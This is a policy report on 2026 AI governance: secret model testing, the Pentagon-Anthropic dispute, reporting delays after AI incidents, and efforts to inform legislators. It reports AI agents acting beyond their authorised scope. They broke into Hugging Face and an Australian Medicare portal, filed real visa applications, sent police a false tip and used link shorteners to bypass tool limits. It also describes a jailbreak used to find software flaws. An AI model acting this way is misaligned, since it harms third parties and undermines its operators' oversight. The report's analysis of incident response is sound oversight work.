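There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A test of whether a model can break into a particular kind of system may reveal a flaw that nobody has fixed, or a technique the NSA uses. Leaked questions would make the scores unreliable. A published threshold would let a developer aim just below it.

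These reasons don't cover the whole framework. Publishing how a company enters the process, how long officials have to answer and how disagreements are handled would not reveal how to attack a computer. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House declared the framework final on 3 August but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. CBS News (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes a meeting with developers on 3 December about the company-run controls promised in the September accord. By then the framework had been final for four months, and the public could not tell whether any developer was using it.

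Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models into federal systems could make those systems a target.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When Mythos appeared, the government was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and in a statement on 26 February 2026 its chief executive described Claude as extensively deployed there, for work such as intelligence analysis (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*; "Department of War" is the administration's name for the Pentagon). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance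 of Americans.

On 3 March Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged both decisions. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the first, finding that it was invalid under the statute and unconstitutionally punished the company for its public statements about AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

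On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second restriction, which excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain under a law known as FASCSA. This law defines risk more broadly than the first, and the majority held that the Pentagon did not have to show hostile intent. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling, but the restriction remained in force.

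The dispute was mainly about who controls a model's use, which better technical understanding would not have settled, but part of the case was technical. The government first claimed that Anthropic could manipulate the model after the Pentagon installed it, then abandoned the claim. The court accepted a weaker version, that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited Claude's refusal to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and a warning from Anthropic that a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Commanders have a real interest in knowing that software will not refuse an order during an operation.

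Mythos made it harder for the government to avoid Anthropic. About two months after the designation, Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and adopt the company's new models. The NSA had received access to Mythos even though it is part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic. Seeing what the model could do therefore changed officials' behaviour here as well, but it did not resolve the disagreement.

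The episode showed other developers that a company can be excluded from the military's supply chain for imposing a condition on the military. A company aware of this risk may agree to a voluntary process partly from fear, and a government can easily mistake that agreement for trust.

### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Both were offline three days later.

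Anthropic reports in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from both models. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, and Mondaq describes it as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

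Anthropic says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

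If these results are right, officials took a public model offline because of an ability that anyone could already get elsewhere. A tester could have found this out before the directive by running the same prompts on a few older models. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government has published neither its evidence nor its reasoning. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI had stopped publishing by then, so Anthropic is the only public source for this claim.

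The Pentagon dispute gives some reason to suspect a political motive, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya discusses the suspension in the context of that dispute. No public document shows that the dispute caused the directive. Another plausible explanation is that there was no agreed way to judge a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. An official told only that someone had bypassed a dangerous model's safeguards might reasonably have feared that the bypass was serious.

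Anthropic has since proposed to rate jailbreaks on four points:

- how much ability they add beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack they help with
- how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack
- how easily someone can find them.

The scale is sensible, but Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. If the government adopts it unchanged, developers will have written the test for when officials may act against them.

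The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It had also promised officials earlier access to major models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for tests. These promises go beyond the order. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

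"Approve" is a surprising word four weeks after an order that disclaimed any system of permission, but the disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models and leaves older powers such as export controls untouched. OpenAI faced a similar obstacle that month. The government allowed it to begin a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and the company objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default", according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Both developers asked for a fixed procedure, and Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear technical standards. Although the process was officially voluntary, the administration had ended up granting permission case by case.

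### Risks that nobody had demonstrated

The order's tests cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI's agreements let it test for biological misuse, but the order created no threshold, early access or trusted partners for that risk. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the White House's statement of 3 December includes biosecurity among the areas that companies' own controls should monitor. The companies will design those controls themselves.

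The government was well prepared to learn about hacking. The NSA and CISA already employed people who could understand Anthropic's evidence, and the danger was easy to demonstrate safely because a tester can attack a copy of a system and then repair the flaw. Biological danger is much harder to demonstrate safely. Nobody can responsibly ask a volunteer to make a pathogen with a model's help, so researchers use written questions or harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Officials have to rely on an argument about how far the results apply to a real weapon. A government that waits for a demonstration as clear as the OpenBSD crash may not get one before an attack occurs.

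Loss of control, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people running it, received even less attention. The order directs prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, which assumes the criminal is human. A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June requires AI systems adopted for national security to be "steerable, and controllable" but does not set up tests of other models. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider shift from AI safety towards AI security.

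Less than six weeks after Trump signed the order, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any human telling them to. The September accord then included controls to keep models out of other people's systems. Officials had again responded to something they had seen, this time an attack on a real company.

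## AI incidents in 2026 and when governments were told

An AI incident occurs when an AI system acts outside its authorised scope or causes harm. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reached real websites or computer systems that they should have left alone, mostly during tests. The organisations running those systems often did not know until the developer contacted them, sometimes months later. The length of these delays, in days, is a rough measure of the gap between what developers and governments know.

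### How long governments waited

The table counts days from the event itself and gives a range where only the month is public.

| Event | Happened | Developer found it | Government learned | Public learned | Days until government learned | Days until public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent reads non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | About 23 September | 83 | About 96 |
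| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | No government system involved | 16 July, from Hugging Face | – | 5 |
| Anthropic model files one US visa application | May | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 130–160 | 131–161 |
| Anthropic model files 19 more | August 2025 or August 2026 | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 403–433 or 38–68 | 404–434 or 39–69 |
| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 81 | 83 |
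| Google model breaks into three companies | May | July or early August (estimate) | No government system involved | September | – | 93–152 |

Accounts of when the Medicare breach happened differ by a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates it to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents that the government tabled in parliament, puts it between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI's email reached the government at 2.42 am on 10 September, which was the morning of 9 September in California. The delay is 83 days in either time zone. The figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

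The visa applications are harder to date. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports a State Department official's statement that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 19 applications in August and one in May, but gives no year. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (PJ Media, 2026), a partisan commentary, places the 19 in August 2025. The official listed August before May, which fits that date, but it remains unconfirmed. If the 19 were submitted in August 2025, the State Department went more than 13 months without learning where they had come from.

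Google's dates are the least complete. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The test took place in May and Google confirmed the breaches in September, more than two months later, so the reported delay probably starts from the day Google learned of the breaches.

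The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

The table omits four break-ins by Anthropic's models, because fewer of their dates are public. Anthropic announced three of them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after reviewing records of its own tests. The fourth happened in January, and Anthropic announced it on 9 September, at least 221 days later. According to SecurityWeek, the first review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR.

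That omission suggests that developers were often unaware of incidents, as well as slow to report them. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at most 54 days to find the breach, and at least 29 more passed before the government was told. In Philadelphia, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and 9 more to tell the police. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, therefore recommends tracking separately when an incident happens, when it is discovered and when notice is given.

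The split matters for lawmakers because a reporting deadline usually starts at discovery. A 72-hour rule would have brought the Medicare notice forward by about 26 days and the Philadelphia notice by 6, but the two governments would still have waited about 57 and 75 days. Such a rule could also discourage developers from looking for incidents, unless the law required them to monitor their models.

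### How the Medicare warning travelled

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

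OpenAI sent its warning to an email address where members of the public report security flaws. Agency staff noticed it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend, they began to test whether the flaw was real and confirmed it on 15 September. They informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline that evening, more than five days after the email arrived.

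The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched earlier in the year, learned of the breach only on 19 September. That day, an aide to the responsible minister texted Services Australia's security chief to ask whether he had involved the institute, and suggested he do so because people would ask when it had heard. He replied that his team had focused on checking and containing the breach. Services Australia had treated it as an ordinary security flaw, marked it "low" impact, and had not consulted the government's AI specialists for nine days.

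OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government added to it. A better address would have saved perhaps a day or two. Officials would also have needed to recognise that an AI agent breaking into a government website mattered even if it had taken nothing sensitive. They had received some general warning on 27 May, when the Home Affairs department told all 104 agencies it advises on such matters that frontier AI was shortening the time available to repair flaws, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026).

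Officials did not want immediate publicity either. On 18 September, ministerial staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, and the security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A short delay can be justified while a flaw can still be exploited, but the portal had already been offline for three days. Requiring developers to tell the government would therefore not guarantee that the public finds out promptly.

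Most of these details are public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence and the government tabled almost 100 pages of it on 23 November. Without her request, Australians would have known how slowly OpenAI had acted but very little about how their own officials handled the warning.

### The Sydney hearing

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, after Sam Altman had declined to attend. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon apologised and conceded that the company's response "was not good enough". Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

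Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. A company has some reason to check first, because a false alarm wastes an agency's time and an inaccurate one may misdirect its staff. But an agency can start repairs with incomplete information. While OpenAI investigated, the portal remained open for at least 29 days to anyone else who discovered the same flaw. Kwon accepted that it was better to notify people early with partial information and promised that OpenAI would do so in future.

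The committee also questioned Anthropic, whose head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that the company had searched for similar cases on Australian government systems and found none. He said Anthropic would notify Australian authorities of any such activity "within a matter of days, or sooner". When he testified, Anthropic had known about the Philadelphia tip for about a week and had not yet told the police there. "A matter of days" might include a delay of nine days, which is a good reason for a law to set a specific number.

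Both companies said they would welcome compulsory reporting. The government wanted developers to notify both the affected organisation and the Signals Directorate, so that a warning would no longer depend on one inbox. In late September, ASPI reported that ministers hoped to introduce the legislation before the end of the year, but by late November Information Age gave the date as 2027.

### Whether the victims could have noticed

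Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed. The agency had not noticed the breach in 83 days, which supports that view. It had the portal's logs but no reason to examine them until OpenAI's email. Once staff knew what to look for, they could use the logs to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted.

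The visa applications gave officials even less to notice. The model used a public form, left the applications incomplete, and did not compromise the department's systems. An incomplete application from a model probably looks much like one from a careless traveller. In Philadelphia, a spam filter stopped the false tip before it reached investigators, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The filter prevented harm without anyone learning that an AI company's test had produced the message.

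Private companies sometimes missed break-ins too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) reports that the three break-ins Anthropic announced in July went undetected. Hugging Face was the exception, as its staff detected and contained the attack, then announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were responsible. METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part, so this attack was probably much easier to notice than one agent's visit to a statistics portal.

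Hugging Face could see the attack but needed OpenAI to identify whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI did so on 21 July, ten days after the attack began, in an announcement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. OpenAI may have disclosed this partly because a developer has little to gain from silence once the victim has gone public.

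Outside researchers sometimes notice incidents too. The research lab Transluce recorded a failed attempt on the US Education Department's website by agents that probably belonged to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. The article also reports that OpenAI had disclosed unintended interactions between its agents and the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

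Developers have the best view because they can read a record of what each agent did, but that does not mean they were looking. On 10 August, several members of Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone at the company or its testing partner Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July. According to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic did not address the question in its reply, so the members asked again. The answer would help to show whether Anthropic missed a warning or had no monitoring that could have produced one.

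A government cannot easily reconstruct an incident without the developer's records. An AI system may respond differently to the same conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed this problem at a NIST workshop in May, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If a developer does not keep the original records, an investigator may never be able to establish what happened.

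### The White House's reporting demand

On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Trump also named Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from CAISI. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

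The Force received its first case within a week. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October and contacted the Force the next day. It then published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described cases involving federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It considered these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

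That same day the Force's leaders said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents, repair any harm and cooperate with law enforcement, and called the process "not optional". As Curi and colleagues note, the leaders did not explain what would happen to companies that failed to comply. They also cited no law, but mentioned a "memorandum of understanding" with developers, presumably the September accord, which is voluntary. Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report incidents of this kind.

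The threat of prosecution is currently small. The main American law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and Fischer and Presta doubt that prosecutors could identify a responsible person when an agent acted on its own. In November the Justice Department announced a task force that will develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force's founding memorandum concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies.

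Developers may still obey the Force for fear of angering officials who can harm them even if they have broken no reporting rule. Ferguson's agency was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline. But the statement did not define "incident" or "immediately", so a cautious company might report every trivial event while another reported almost none.

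The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. This began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the members commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. They discussed no new laws or rules. They also assigned Michael to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and other problems. The government had told companies six days earlier that they had to report, but it was only starting to design a way for them to do so.

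### The ten practices of October 2026

The most useful part of the American response came from technical agencies. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on 16 October, sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. CAISI helped to write them. The document recommends that developers give agents only the access they need, restrict their internet use to approved addresses where possible, and tell them clearly what is off limits. AISI had not taken these precautions in its July test. The document also advises developers to keep evidence and make sure their monitoring works before restarting an agent.

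The agencies introduced the term "control incident" for cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's explicit or implicit limits. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker tricked the agent into it. This definition is much broader than SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, which mostly requires death, injury or enormous damage.

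It also covers cases that ordinary security rules would miss. A cybersecurity incident compromises a computer system or its information. The visa applications didn't do that, but the model submitted real forms when it had been told to use a practice one, so Hoefer thinks they look much like a control incident. The Medicare breach was probably both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident.

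Under the agencies' definition of loss of control, it matters whether the operator directed the particular action, and nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some people dispute that such events involve a loss of control. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued after the attack that the models had pursued the task OpenAI gave them and that a badly designed reward was to blame. She may be right about the cause, but a government that needs to warn a victim can apply the agencies' test without first settling why the model behaved as it did.

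The word "significant" is more open to dispute. The agencies plan to develop severity scores, but until they do, each developer has to decide how serious an unauthorised action must be to count as significant. Anthropic's report of 9 October included cases of models using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Another company could reasonably have considered this too minor to report.

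Developers should also report near misses, events that could easily have become control incidents. These are valuable because they are likely to outnumber accidents, and a regulator can see from them which safeguards keep almost failing. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies ask companies to meet any existing legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA, share information about control incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

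It is unclear how many reports, if any, developers have filed under the practices. The reports go to CAISI and the NSA, which need not publish them, and CAISI had stopped publishing most of its work by then. Regularly publishing the number of reports, without company names, would let Congress see whether the voluntary approach was working and would reveal little that could help an attacker.

Companies have good reasons to hesitate before reporting an incident. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. The same facts would help a victim sue or a prosecutor bring charges. Legislators could encourage honesty by limiting the use in court of reports made promptly, but they would then have to decide how much evidence a victim should lose. In the meantime, a company's lawyers will probably advise it to share as little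 as possible.

Mandatory federal reporting may begin with the military. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in New York's and Illinois's laws. But Fischer and Presta note that these state laws define an incident much as California's does, and that no escape so far has clearly met the definition.

### Whether cooperation worked

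Defenders of the developers can point out that without the companies, governments would know almost nothing about these incidents. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. It said it was spending over $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised processors to search about 50 petabytes of data for further cases. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. No government has the records or the equipment for such a search. Both companies published findings that embarrassed them, and Anthropic gave METR at least eight weeks to investigate its break-ins independently.

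Some of this information was also immediately useful. Services Australia closed its portal within a day of confirming the flaw, and its staff could check OpenAI's account against their own logs. A government can cooperate in this way without understanding how a frontier model works, but it needs someone who can recognise a credible warning and knows whom to call.

Critics reply that developers chose when to speak, whom to tell and what to leave out. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after finding the Medicare breach before disclosing it, and Google said nothing publicly until a newspaper asked. The public record is also incomplete, and it favours developers that never read their logs, because they have nothing to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic may look worse than their competitors partly because they searched more thoroughly.

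The critics have the stronger case on whether governments can rely on this arrangement. Disclosure was valuable, but Australian officials had little practical means of learning about the Medicare breach without OpenAI's help. Legal power alone would not have changed this, because a government cannot demand documents about an event it has never heard of. Even in the EU, where reporting is compulsory, officials learned of some incidents from the press.

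Developers might also have disclosed much less if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack on its systems. The attack led OpenAI to review past tests, and it found the Australian breaches during that review. Without the review, OpenAI might not have found the Medicare breach, and the email to Services Australia might never have been sent. Anthropic's first announcement came nine days after OpenAI's and referred to it, so the same attack probably prompted Anthropic's search.

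## Efforts to inform legislators in Washington and London

Usually only a legislature can impose a lasting duty on developers to report incidents or submit models for testing. Few legislators had thought much about frontier AI before 2023, and advocates, universities and developers have tried to inform them since. Politicians were more willing to listen than many advocates had expected. But by December 2026 neither Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a law on the safety of frontier models, so legislators evidently need more than information before they act.

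### The Senate's hearings and forums

On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry. Altman proposed that a new agency license the most powerful models. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to tell him in plain English what rules to adopt, then asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer them. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

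The senators wanted to learn, but Kennedy was asking the head of a company to suggest both the rules and the regulator. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, saw the hearing as part of a habit of leaving AI policy to technologists, even on questions outside their field. His example was a task force that studied whether the government should provide researchers with shared computing power. Congress required all 12 of the task force's leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report explained at length how to run such a service but spent only two paragraphs on the problem the service was supposed to solve, which Mittelsteadt thought was a question for economists. He doubted that a lack of computing power held many people back. Klyman and colleagues later estimated a thousandfold gap between companies and universities, which suggests he was wrong about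 academic research. But he was right that the task force should have examined the question.

Altman's proposal spread quickly. Nine days after the hearing, legislators in Pennsylvania introduced a bill to study licensing. Congress never adopted the idea.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. Mittelsteadt welcomed his plan to invite workers, community leaders and national security experts as well as AI experts. The first forum included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, along with union and civil rights leaders. It was held in private, so the public could not judge what senators asked or learned. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left most of the lawmaking to committees. Neither the hearing nor the forums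 led to a federal law on frontier models.

### One advocate's meetings with congressional staff

In the same month as Altman's hearing, Akash Wasil of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, went to Washington to find out what congressional offices thought about the dangers of AI. He had done little policy work before and got many of his meetings by emailing strangers. By the end of June he had held between 50 and 70 meetings, which he describes in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with hath, a user of the online forum LessWrong.

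Wasil mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. They asked him what a large language model was and how many companies worked on frontier AI. Few had firm views on whether AI could cause human extinction, and many found the idea plausible, though he had expected some to dismiss it as science fiction. They were often glad that somebody was working on the problem but had no plans to work on it themselves.

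About 10% of the offices were thinking of introducing legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Wasil counted roughly four staffers, one Republican and three Democrats, who cared a great deal about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill along. That was fewer than one for every 12 meetings, but he thought finding them probably accounted for most of the trip's value. A busy office can do much more with two pages of legislative text than with a warning. Many staffers asked whether he had a draft bill, and he regretted not bringing one.

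Wasil acknowledged that his impressions were hard to verify, because staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and would not have told him if he had wasted their time. He paid more attention to what they did afterwards, such as sending him drafts or introducing him to colleagues. He rarely emphasised loss of control, so we can infer little from the friendly reception about how staff would have responded to that argument on its own.

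A commenter under *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 was more cynical. The commenter wrote that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen, and that lobbyists supply the expertise to write most bills. This is one anonymous opinion and probably exaggerated, but it is compatible with Wasil's own numbers, since most offices were friendly and very few planned to do anything.

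### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, by which it means AI far more capable than people. In the new American usage, the word means AI in general. García Martínez, one of the group's policy advisers, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, and describes this work in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). Just over a third were MPs and a similar share sat in the House of Lords. The rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

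She estimated that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from occasionally using a chatbot for tasks such as drafting a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and a parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. The White House accord of September 2026 relies on much the same assumption.

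At each briefing, ControlAI asked for public support for a short statement. The statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority, says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met signed it, although staffers and MPs had warned the group that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

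Support then grew faster. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez) reports 140 introductory briefings and more than 100 supporters by February 2026. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza) counts 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting.

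The assessment by lgonza ranks ControlAI's campaign among the fastest of its kind in recent British history. It was written by members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they disclosed. The figures are more mixed than the conclusion. ControlAI gained about eight supporters a month from December 2024. The People's Pledge, which campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on EU membership, gained about seven a month, counting only MPs. The Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, averaged about ten. ControlAI had a much less familiar cause, no contacts in Parliament and only about three people doing this work. The Big Ask counted signatures on a parliamentary motion, a fairly easy request to make of an MP, but it got its law after three and a half years.

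A signature also doesn't show how much a politician understands. García Martínez treats it as a sign of understanding, but she also found that members became more comfortable signing once trusted colleagues had signed. That effect could explain much of the increase from a third to nearly a half. People who accept a 45-minute briefing on AI are probably also more curious about it than those who ignore the invitation. The supporters include only about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%.

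Neither Wasil nor García Martínez tested what listeners knew before and after a meeting. A university could do this fairly cheaply by giving a short quiz to a few hundred offices, arranging briefings for a randomly chosen half, and repeating the quiz six months later. The researchers could also compare how many questions, amendments and bills came from each half, to see whether briefings change what politicians do as well as what they know. An advocate's count of supporters cannot show either change, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without the briefing.

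Some of ControlAI's supporters went further than signing. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates that touched on superintelligence, one of them about an international moratorium. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Sobel had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. The Commons had not considered it by early May. Ministers proposed much narrower changes to the same bill in October.

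The group has had less time in Washington. ControlAI claims to have briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, but only 18 were members, according to lgonza's breakdown of roughly the first nine months. Some in Congress also lacked basic knowledge. García Martínez quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who met at least five offices in December 2024 that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later, the advocate met a representative who did not know that people cannot simply read a language model's workings. The Insight Forums had ended more than a year earlier, so whatever senators learned there had not reached everyone in Congress.

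### Who supplies the expertise

ControlAI's briefings are a form of advocacy. Its staff believe that nobody can develop superintelligence safely, and they choose evidence that supports this view. García Martínez found that several parliamentarians, who were used to hearing technology companies describe AI's benefits, welcomed hearing about its risks. Legislators who hear from both sides still need someone to tell them which claims are sound.

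Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to inform legislators about technology, and closed it in 1995, when Newt Gingrich's Republicans were cutting the size of government. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, committee chairs requested studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the results. The office produced some 750 reports, roughly 33 a year. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says such an adviser is valuable because it helps legislators "understand what they're not being told".

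The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 to do some of this work. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100, but Kosar calls it only "better than nothing". Germany kept its equivalent of the American office, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared. German legislators had this independent advice while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, though the study did not lead to a separate German law on frontier AI.

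Fellowships supply some of the technical knowledge that Washington lacks. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains conservative staff and helps run a network whose members travel to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Stanford also teaches congressional staff. Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023) reports that 28 attended a three-day workshop there that summer, including aides to the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and the Republican senator Rick Scott. That is a small number for a Congress with 535 voting members.

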